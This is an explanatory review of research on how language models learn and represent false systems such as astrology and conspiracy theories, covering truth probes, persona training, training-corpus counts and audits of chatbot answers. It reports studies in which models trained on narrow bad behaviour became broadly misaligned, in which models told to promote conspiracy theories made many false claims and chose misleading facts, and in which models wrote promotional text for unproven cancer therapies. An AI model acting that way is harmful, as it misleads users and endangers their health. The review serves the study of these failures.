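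The result may not extend to everything in a model's training data. Language models identify Hogwarts as fictional, even though much of the text they were trained on never says so. Their training data also includes many pages that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books, and fine-tuning on one invented claim includes nothing comparable. Mayne and colleagues informally report that when they mixed equal numbers of documents supporting a claim and documents denying it within the same sentence, belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero, so denials placed this way can apparently outweigh a good deal of false text.

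*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on false claims paired with corrections, but warns that too much of this data might teach them the misinformation instead. Negation Neglect suggests that the wording of the corrections matters at least as much as the amount of data.

For astrology, the protection is probably uneven. Sceptics often write that birth dates don't shape temperament, so a model's training data contains explicit denials of that claim. But hardly anyone writes that Venus does not rule Libra. On questions like that, the training data contains astrologers' own text and at most a general warning that astrology is false, which is the kind of label that failed in these experiments.

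## What models represent internally as true

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by what it wrote. But a model that plays an astrologer and a model that treats astrology as fact can write the same sentence. Several groups of researchers have therefore examined the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a claim.

### How a truth probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 entries. To train a truth probe, researchers feed the model hundreds of simple statements they know to be true or false, such as ones about which country a city is in, and record the activations at the last token of each. Then, without changing the model, they use a statistical method, usually logistic regression, to find a weight for every entry so that the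 weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define a *truth direction* in the space of activations.

To use the probe, researchers give the model a new statement and calculate the same weighted sum. The sums have no natural unit, so researchers often rescale them so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that such a sum separates true from false statements in large models, and many later studies reuse their statements.

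*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most probes measure a statement's distance from the boundary between true and false, which is not a probability. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model gives the claim a 50% chance. A probe with only these two classes must also assign one of them to statements that are neither true nor false, and may do so with high confidence. "Venus rules Libra" could be such a statement.

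### A truth signal in a one-layer network

Besides calculating what a text predictor gains by tracking truth, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a network with a single layer can do it. Each of their miniature documents has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". After the first three tokens, the network predicts the fourth in these steps:

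1. **Stored fact.** The token "France" makes the network add the attribute that usually follows it, "Paris", to its activations.
2. **Comparison.** The attribute that the text actually states makes the network subtract that attribute. If the text says "Paris", the two contributions cancel. If it says "Lima", a positive trace of Paris and a negative trace of Lima remain. The same thing happens with subjects, since the network subtracts "France" and adds whichever subject the stated attribute normally belongs to.
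3. **Rescaling.** A normalisation step divides the activations by their overall length. The leftovers from a false statement increase that length, so the division shrinks everything else, including the stored answer for Japan.

If all four contributions have a strength of 1, the remainder has length 0 after a true first statement and length 2 after a false one. The network therefore predicts "Tokyo" confidently after "France, Paris", but spreads its probability more widely after "France, Lima". In the trained network, a probe could separate true from false texts only after the normalisation step.

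The network learned this in two phases. In one experiment with 512 subjects and 99% truthful texts, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. At that point, it still gave the correct second attribute after a false first statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the network became less confident after false statements at roughly the same time. Small models trained on real facts in ordinary sentences went through the same phases. When every text was truthful, the fully trained version never formed the direction, so a model may need some falsehoods in its training data before it represents falsity.

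"True" still means only the most frequent answer in training. If 80% of the texts gave Lima as the capital of France, the network would store Lima, and "Paris" would produce the mismatch. The false statements were also random, so memorising them didn't help the network predict text. With a coherent false system, storing a second answer for each subject would help. To compare a statement with the right stored answer, the network would then need to identify which of the two sources wrote it, and the experiments don't show how it would do that.

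Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the correct ending of the next one was about 4.5 times less probable than after two true sentences. They then shifted the activations in one layer along the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences, so the direction influences what the model writes. But all the sentences were about languages, and the model could have been responding only to errors about languages in this text. The test doesn't show that a false claim about one topic, such as astrology, makes a model assign a higher probability to false claims about another, such as vaccines.

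### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used probes to study models that speak as people from the past. Their 15 characters include Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus, and five general types such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have accepted that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves.

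Without any role-play, the accepted and rejected claims had nearly the same average probe score in Llama 3.3 70B. Old books repeat many of the accepted claims and probably few of the rejected ones, so repetition in old books doesn't seem to raise a claim's score. But modern books that call ideas such as the ether obsolete may cancel out any such effect.

A separate probe distinguished the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The network therefore has information about what an era believed that is distinct from its truth signal. This result would be expected if the model keeps superseded science apart from current science, though the second probe may partly be responding to differences in wording.

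The researchers then gave the models characters in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts that never named the person. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The more extensive *Open Character Training* used a written description of the character's worldview to train the model to prefer replies that fitted it, then trained the model on reflections about itself in that role.

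For comparison, they used *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Their Llama model, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score (0 is false, 1 is true) | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
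| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern falsehoods that the character would have accepted. The misaligned model was tested on different statements, with its probe score covering denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, and its other two figures covering 13 kinds of falsehood. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the claim into the model's first reply, then asked whether it was sure and added that many experts disagreed.

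Persona fine-tuning produced convincing characters, who gave the right identity 98% of the time, but it barely changed the truth signal. The models defended true statements from the character's era in 65% of conversations, falsehoods accepted in that era in 14%, and falsehoods rejected in that era in 0.5%. They often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character. For example, a model speaking as Darwin can give up belief in the ether as soon as someone questions it.

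The three probe scores aren't strictly comparable. The 0.12 measures how much the scores of accepted falsehoods rose relative to those of rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the relative rise is 0.20 with a probe retrained on the altered model, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 when that probe is recalibrated on the altered model. The accepted falsehoods rose relative to the rejected ones by every method, but it's hard to say by how much.

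Models with Open Character Training also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This could mean that a false worldview had begun to damage the models' established knowledge. However, the character's prompt was in place during testing, so the denials may be part of the role.

Giving the model a character lowered the probe's scores for every category of statement, but least for falsehoods the character would have accepted. On the probe's raw scale at layer 30, a system prompt lowered the scores of these accepted falsehoods by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for rejected falsehoods and 1.61 for statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. So the character's false beliefs dropped less than other statements, but the role didn't make them look true. Part of this effect wasn't specific to the character. A list of the character's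 biographical facts produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of falsehood, while facts about other characters produced a gap of 0.67 and neutral encyclopedia-style facts 0.33.

Emergent misalignment also affected conspiracy theories. Conspiracy claims, such as that the Moon landing was staged, rose by 0.16 in Llama and 0.18 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.02 in a smaller Qwen model. Plain factual errors rose by 0.01 in Llama. This pattern resembles the spread of credulity in Graham's food-safety model. But conspiracy theories didn't stand out in Llama, where cynical statements about kindness rose by 0.12 and statements endorsing betrayal by 0.13. The misaligned models also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, so some of their firmness is a general resistance to correction.

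### Astrologers and Ptolemaic astronomers

The historical statements came from the researchers, whereas von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested answers that models wrote in character. Their 15 characters include an astrologer, a conspiracy theorist, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a chemist who believes in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials released. They asked each character about 100 yes/no questions and collected 8,916 answers from three models, which gave half the answers in character and half as ordinary assistants. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly.

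The test is whether a probe ranks the assistant's answers above the character's. The measure is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| How the researchers trained the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer is more probable | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
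|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Plain facts, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first test, a probe can do well just by recognising the character's prompt. The second test removes that clue, and two of the probes score below chance. The last two tests are designed to find the reason. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes wrong answers more probable. In the other, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction that the wrong answer follows. Nearly all the older probes fail this last test badly, which suggests that they partly measure whether an answer follows instructions.

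Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the bottom row to pass the last two tests, so its perfect scores there aren't surprising. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more informative, because the probe was trained only on cities, translations and chemical symbols. When Llama 3.3 70B plays an astrologer, its activations still show which answer contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant. This is fairly strong evidence that the model keeps these false systems separate from its default answers.

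The study can't detect a false claim that the ordinary assistant also accepts, because the researchers removed questions that the assistant got wrong. Their probe may also have undiscovered weaknesses. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for confusions, including one about a character's private beliefs, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

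### Claims from training and claims from the prompt

Training on consistent documents can shift the truth signal in a way role-play mostly doesn't. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four matched sets of about 12,000 documents each. The sets described the same uses of AI chatbots but gave people different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them.

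The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using only statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to every copy. In each copy, the account it had learned scored higher than the other three accounts, and the result held when the researchers negated the statements. Because the claims were the same for every copy, wording alone can't explain the differences between copies.

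In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger studied a version of Qwen3-8B trained to accept any claim tagged in its prompt. To test whether the model still represented tagged false claims as false, they used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words those activations make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

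Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model's averages were nearly equal, at 0.013 and 0.010. Models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for false facts that other copies had learned. The trained model also maintained a false claim through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

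A control experiment makes it less clear that the trained models believe the claims. When the researchers put other simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and a little over 0.3 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it was 1.46 in the original and close to zero in the trained ones. Training therefore weakened the signal for falsehoods in general, and the tag removed most of what was left. A low count shows that the model doesn't flag a claim in that position, but it might still flag the same claim elsewhere.

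The lens also didn't predict which claims the trained model would retain. The correlation between how much the lens flagged a claim and whether the model retained it was 0.03. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model more often retained claims that the lens flagged less.

### Likelihood, coherence and majority opinion

A probe trained on plain facts might measure how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true, since true sentences about capital cities are usually more probable. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the first probe in the table ranked correct answers higher even where earlier examples had made the wrong answer more probable, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But this result concerns only probability in one particular prompt, so a probe could still be tracking how often the training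 text states a claim, as in the small network of Ravfogel and colleagues.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found that probes trained on facts about the real world also separate true from false statements about fictional worlds, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. The probes seem to respond to whether a statement agrees with what people write about its subject, so this result doesn't show that the model thinks Frodo existed. "Venus rules Libra" would probably also score as true, which would show only that the model knows what astrology claims. Contact points are more informative because texts disagree about them.

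The same study found that probes trained on ordinary truths performed close to chance when a model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues argue that general and subject-specific truth directions coexist. Pushing activations along a subject-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general one made it slightly worse. Ravfogel's successful intervention in Llama fits this, because the direction came from the same kind of sentence it was tested on.

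Probe results also depend on how researchers build the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions change with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA performed close to chance on some other datasets. A single probe reading of a pseudoscientific claim is therefore weak evidence of whether the model represents the claim as true, even if the probe did well on its training examples.

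Coherence is harder to rule out as an explanation for probe results, because the accounts that Kumar and colleagues taught their models were both consistent and frequent in the new training text. A probe tracking either property would give the same result as one tracking belief. Some evidence suggests that probe scores don't behave like a consistent reasoner's beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked pairs of statements against four inequalities that coherent probabilities must satisfy. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs satisfied all four, though the test was very strict and allowed almost no rounding error.

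### Telling a quarantined system from a believed one

A false system is *quarantined* if the model can reproduce it but treats its claims as things that other people say. It is believed if the model also treats them as true when nobody else is speaking. The two possibilities predict different probe readings, and so does a probe that only follows the majority of the training text:

| Statement | Quarantined system | Believed system | Probe that follows the majority |
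|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim at a contact point, with no speaker named | False | True | Whichever answer is more common |
| The same claim while the model plays a believer | False | True | Whichever answer is more common |
| "Astrologers hold that" followed by the claim | True | True | True |
| A false claim that most of the training text supports | False | True | True |
| A consequence of the system that no text states | False | True | No clear prediction |

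The second row suggests quarantine for the personas that von Klinski and colleagues tested. The probe that distinguished accepted historical falsehoods from rejected ones is related to the third row, because it shows that a model can represent who believes a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Neither result rules out that a probe tracks the majority view rather than truth, since most modern text about the shape of the Earth or the Moon landing is correct.

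The fourth row could rule it out, but only if we know how often each answer occurs in the training text. Krestnikov's small models would suit this test because some learned from a corpus in which 80% of the solutions followed a false rule. On Ravfogel's account, a probe fitted to other facts should score that rule's answers as true. If it scored them as false, the signal would have to come from something other than frequency.

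The last row describes a test of whether the claims belong to one system. Researchers could implant one astrological claim in a model and see whether the scores of other astrological claims rise, including claims about combinations of planets and houses that no document mentions. If the scores rose only when the model was playing an astrologer, the system would still be quarantined. If they also rose for plain statements with no speaker, and the model began to use the claims in practical tasks, belief would be the better description.

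## Conspiracy and pseudoscience text in training corpora and in deployed models' answers

Researchers need to know which answer is more common in the training text before they can tell whether a truth probe detects the truth or only the majority view. Some large training corpora are public, so researchers can search them for particular claims and compare the counts with the answers of models trained on them.

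### Twelve medical claims in public training text

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for 12 disputed medical claims in three collections. The largest, Dolma, has 2.3 trillion tokens. For each claim, they found the documents containing both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and took up to 100 in which the two words appear close together. GPT-4o then classified each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither, and the researchers scaled the results up to the whole collection. The table shows seven of the claims in Dolma, with the last column calculated from the other two.

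| Claim | Supporting share of documents that take a side | Supporting documents | Opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets relieve arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| The Gerson diet treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| 5G is linked to COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 |
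| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 8,000 |

Opposing documents outnumber supporting ones for nine of the 12 claims. With at most 100 documents sampled per claim, a percentage could easily be off by ten points, so the split for the Gerson diet is roughly even.

The supporting text in Dolma for all 12 claims totals about 97,000 documents, which would be 0.004% of the collection at 1,000 tokens each. But 12 medical claims are a small sample of pseudoscience, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how much of any large collection is pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

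*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) found that GPT-3 was less likely to produce misinformation about vaccines and autism than about some other topics, and suggested as a possible reason that its training text contained more debunking of the claim that vaccines cause autism. GPT-3 wasn't trained on Dolma, but the autism claim does have the most opposing documents there of the 12 claims. However, the share of documents supporting it isn't unusual, and the share may matter more than the number. When Jia and colleagues questioned models trained on these collections, the models' support for a claim tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than their number. None of the three models denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which have the highest shares of supporting documents.

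Frequency matching predicts this result, but the evidence is thin because it comes from 12 claims and fairly small models that are now old. The counts may also overstate how much debunking helps. A page that explains the Gerson diet at length and rejects it in the last line counts as opposing the diet, but Mayne's experiments with labelled documents suggest that a model could still learn the claim from it.

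Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from research papers. A model could therefore use the type of source to distinguish many of these claims from mainstream medicine.

### What filters leave in

Developers filter web text before training on it. For example, *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ended with 23.6 billion. Removing duplicates discarded 72% of the pages, and keeping only English discarded about half of the rest. A final set of quality rules removed about a third of what remained.

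Those rules reject, among other things, pages that have fewer than 50 words, contain a lot of repetition or include more than ten words from a list of obscenities. None of them tests whether a page is true, so an ordinary horoscope column of reasonable length would pass them all.

Removing duplicates helps a little with copied testimony, since a conspiracy article that appears on 50 websites may end up as a few documents. But when 50 astrologers restate the same rule in their own words, all 50 versions stay in the corpus.

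Hojel and colleagues also labelled every remaining page by subject and technical correctness, which could provide a rough estimate of the missing total. Their subject numbers are compatible with the Dewey library system, where astrology falls under 133. But pages debunking astrology would get the same number, so someone would still have to separate them from pages promoting it.

Other filters keep a named kind of text and discard everything else. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes these from filters that remove a named kind. Filters that choose what to keep might remove more pseudoscience, depending on what they favour. According to *AboutMe* (2024), GPT-3's developers used a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the OpenWebText collection. DCLM-baseline, a widely used collection, keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble examples of instruction-following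 and posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

These classifiers measure how closely a page resembles a preferred kind of page, so they probably discard a rambling conspiracy post more often than a clear astrological explanation of what Mars in the tenth house means, although the explanation is just as false.

Changes in web access may also favour misinformation. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and on sites that a rating organisation classed as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Among sites with such a file, 60% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from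 23% in September 2023.

Models may not be training on more misinformation as a result, because compliance with the file is voluntary, publishers can license their articles to developers, and the archives already hold older copies of many news pages. The study measured permissions, not the contents of any training collection. Still, a developer who collects only what sites leave open will get a growing share of misinformation.

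### Agreement with general suspicions and particular theories

Questionnaires are one way to see what models have learned from this text. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) combined four questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking, for a total of 126 statements. They had four open models rate each statement from 1 (disagreement) to 5 (agreement), with 3 as neutral. The models, which had between 24 and 32 billion parameters, were Gemma 3, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small.

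The models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (an average of 3.8) and slightly that nothing is a coincidence (3.4). Statements about powerful secret groups and mistrust of science scored lower, and statements about UFOs and aliens averaged 2.2. Corso and colleagues conjecture that training concentrates on specific, explicit beliefs, while a general conspiratorial outlook is harder to target or gets less attention.

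That may be right, but many of the general statements are also reasonable. One is that politicians usually don't reveal the true motives for their decisions. The models rated it 3.9 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it 4.05. Someone can agree with it without believing in any secret plot. Developers would have no need to train models against it, and there is no clear way to check it against established knowledge.

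A conspiratorial leaning is more plausible in the responses to the statement that events which seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities. The models averaged 3.8 on this statement, and people averaged 2.88. Even this score is hard to interpret, because the researchers describe their approach as predicting how a person would respond. A model might give a high score because it expects respondents to be suspicious.

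Prompts had a much larger effect. When the researchers listed statements from one group as the model's beliefs, average agreement rose above 4.5 for every group of conspiracy statements, while agreement with unrelated control statements barely changed. In most of these tests, the listed beliefs came from a different group than the one being measured. A model told that it believes nothing is a coincidence, for example, also tends to endorse claims about aliens and hidden rulers. This is consistent with the idea of a conspiratorial persona and resembles the spread of credulity in Graham's model after training on food-safety answers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the theories fit together logically.

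### Models told to promote a conspiracy theory

A model can also argue for a theory that it represents as false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four relevant experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

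A separate language model with web access checked the factual claims in each conversation. It rated about nine in ten of the participants' theories as false. The table covers the conversations in which the model talking with participants was instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False share of its claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
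| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Arguing against the theory worked about as well. It lowered belief by 11 to 13 points with the three versions of GPT-4o, and by 17 to 25 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini.

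The effect of the accuracy instruction is the most informative result about what a model represents as true. The instruction told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, without identifying which ones were accurate. The share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, close to the 4.0% when it argued against theories under the same instruction. So GPT-4o must have been able to distinguish false claims from true ones fairly well, even though it had used the false ones without the instruction. In some conversations where it didn't comply, it set out to support the theory but began presenting facts and ended up arguing against it.

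The instruction didn't make the model harmless. Some conversations consisted almost entirely of accurate claims and still raised belief, because the model selected suggestive facts and left out the context. A model or human reader checking claims one at a time would miss this.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. It promoted the theory in 21% of conversations, declined in 16% and argued against it in 62%, so the abstract's statement that it "almost entirely refused" is a bit too strong. The prompt in that experiment explicitly allowed models to invent evidence, so this resistance must have come from GPT-5.2's training. But the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 knew more than the other models about which theories are false. Claude's case suggests that it didn't necessarily, since a model can promote a theory almost every time it is asked and still be able to refute it.

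A model also doesn't need to have seen a particular theory debunked in order to refute it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested models within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered belief in theories about these events by about 7 points more than conversations on an unrelated topic. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advice to be cautious while facts are scarce than it does with old theories.

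This suggests that models have learned a general way of answering conspiracy theories, as well as rebuttals of famous ones. But the models had instructions to reduce belief, so the result doesn't show what they would have said without them.

### When the question assumes the answer

Ordinary users rarely tell a model which side to take, but their wording often reveals what they believe. TruthfulQA, the set of misconception questions that Joshi and colleagues used, was an early test of this kind and includes questions on conspiracies and superstitions. In the original tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful, as expected if models that predict text better also reproduce popular errors better. The questions and model answers have been public for years, so a recent model may do well partly because it was trained on them.

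Jia and colleagues asked about their 12 claims in two ways. Some questions asked about a claim directly, such as "Is there any evidence that vaccines contain microchips?", while others assumed the claim was true, such as "How do vaccines contain microchips?" Four general-purpose models gave answers supporting the claim 10% of the time for the first kind of question and 31% for the second. All four denied the microchip claim when asked directly, but two gave technical-sounding explanations of how the microchips work when the question assumed they existed. For specialised medical models, the rates of supportive answers were 17% and 27%.

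This fits Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that a model responds to false assumptions in a question, and it requires no change in what the models represent as true.

Commercial chatbots seem to resist this better on famous conspiracy theories. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put neutral and leading questions about nine theories to seven chat systems in November 2024. The systems countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, so leading questions did not lower the rate and may have prompted more cautious answers.

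The answers depended much more on the theory in question. The systems firmly rejected claims that the American government was behind the 9/11 attacks, but on the assassination of John F. Kennedy they were often non-committal and presented conspiracy theories and the official account as equally credible. FitzGerald and colleagues think companies build safeguards for selected topics. However, the training text could produce the same pattern, because many respectable authors have treated Kennedy's death as an open question. Outsiders can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

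A study by Bates and colleagues gives some support to the idea that safeguards are selective. They asked six models to make short texts sound more journalistic. The models complied for 40.3% of the excerpts from conspiracy articles, but for only 19.7% of the false claims that fact-checkers had already refuted. The researchers conclude that models recognise known falsehoods better than conspiratorial reasoning. The comparison isn't quite even, since polishing a paragraph is a more natural request than polishing a single claim, but it suggests that less famous theories get past safeguards more easily.

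Small changes in a user's wording can alter models' answers about medicine. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones between March and September 2025. Each test consisted of five messages in which the user, in order, asked about the treatment, mentioned a friend's experience, asked whether the treatment was safe, thanked the model for recommending it and requested promotional text for a blog. A second version changed a few words so that the friend got worse and the treatment was described as "ineffective".

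For alternative therapies, 15.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user was in favour and 1.6% when the user was doubtful. But nearly all the serious failures involved the promotional text in the last message. Across all treatments, the factual accuracy score fell only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3 when the user's view went against the evidence. The user's view affected what the models were willing to write much more than what they stated as fact.

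The same study offers slight evidence of consistency pressure. When the five messages formed one conversation, 8.1% of the conversations with misguided users were unsafe. When the models received each message separately, the figure was 21.2%. A model that has just explained that a therapy is unproven is apparently less likely to then advertise it. The difference may also arise because the full conversation shows that the user has a personal stake, which a lone request for a blog post doesn't reveal.

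None of these audits covers astrology, which would make a useful comparison. Developers have less reason to train a model against horoscopes than against fake cancer cures, so its answers about astrology might stay closer to the web text it was trained on.

### What the finished product hides

After pretraining a chatbot on web text, developers train it further on chosen answers and ratings, and then usually add a system prompt. The further training and the system prompt can each change what the model says about a conspiracy theory without changing much of what it learned earlier.

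FitzGerald and colleagues tested the same Grok model in two modes and found that in "Fun Mode" it more consistently presented conspiracy theories as being as credible as the facts. Its answers in that mode included a joke that the truth about a rigged election was as elusive as dark matter. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Neither episode is good evidence about Grok's training text.

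Testing models without their safeguards gives some evidence of what they learned in pretraining, but the results are mixed. Gemma agreed more with the conspiracy statements in Corso's questionnaire without its safeguards, but GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily with its safeguards as without them. The evidence is also only partial, because a model without safeguards has still been through the rest of its later training, and removing the safeguards may make it more agreeable in general.

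Older models had less of this later training to mask what they had learned from their training text. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) collected theories that GPT-2 produced without being given a topic, including one about a secret government programme to create a super-soldier. This shows that a text predictor can write in the genre, but not whether it would make the same claims in a plain list of facts.

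A more direct test would question an open model such as OLMo, whose training text is public, before and after its later training. Jia's counts already show which answer dominates in that text for 12 claims. If the early version's answers matched those shares and the finished version denied all 12 claims, the later training would explain the change. If the early version already rejected claims that most of its text supports, such as the one about magnets and arthritis, something in pretraining itself would have to make true answers more likely.
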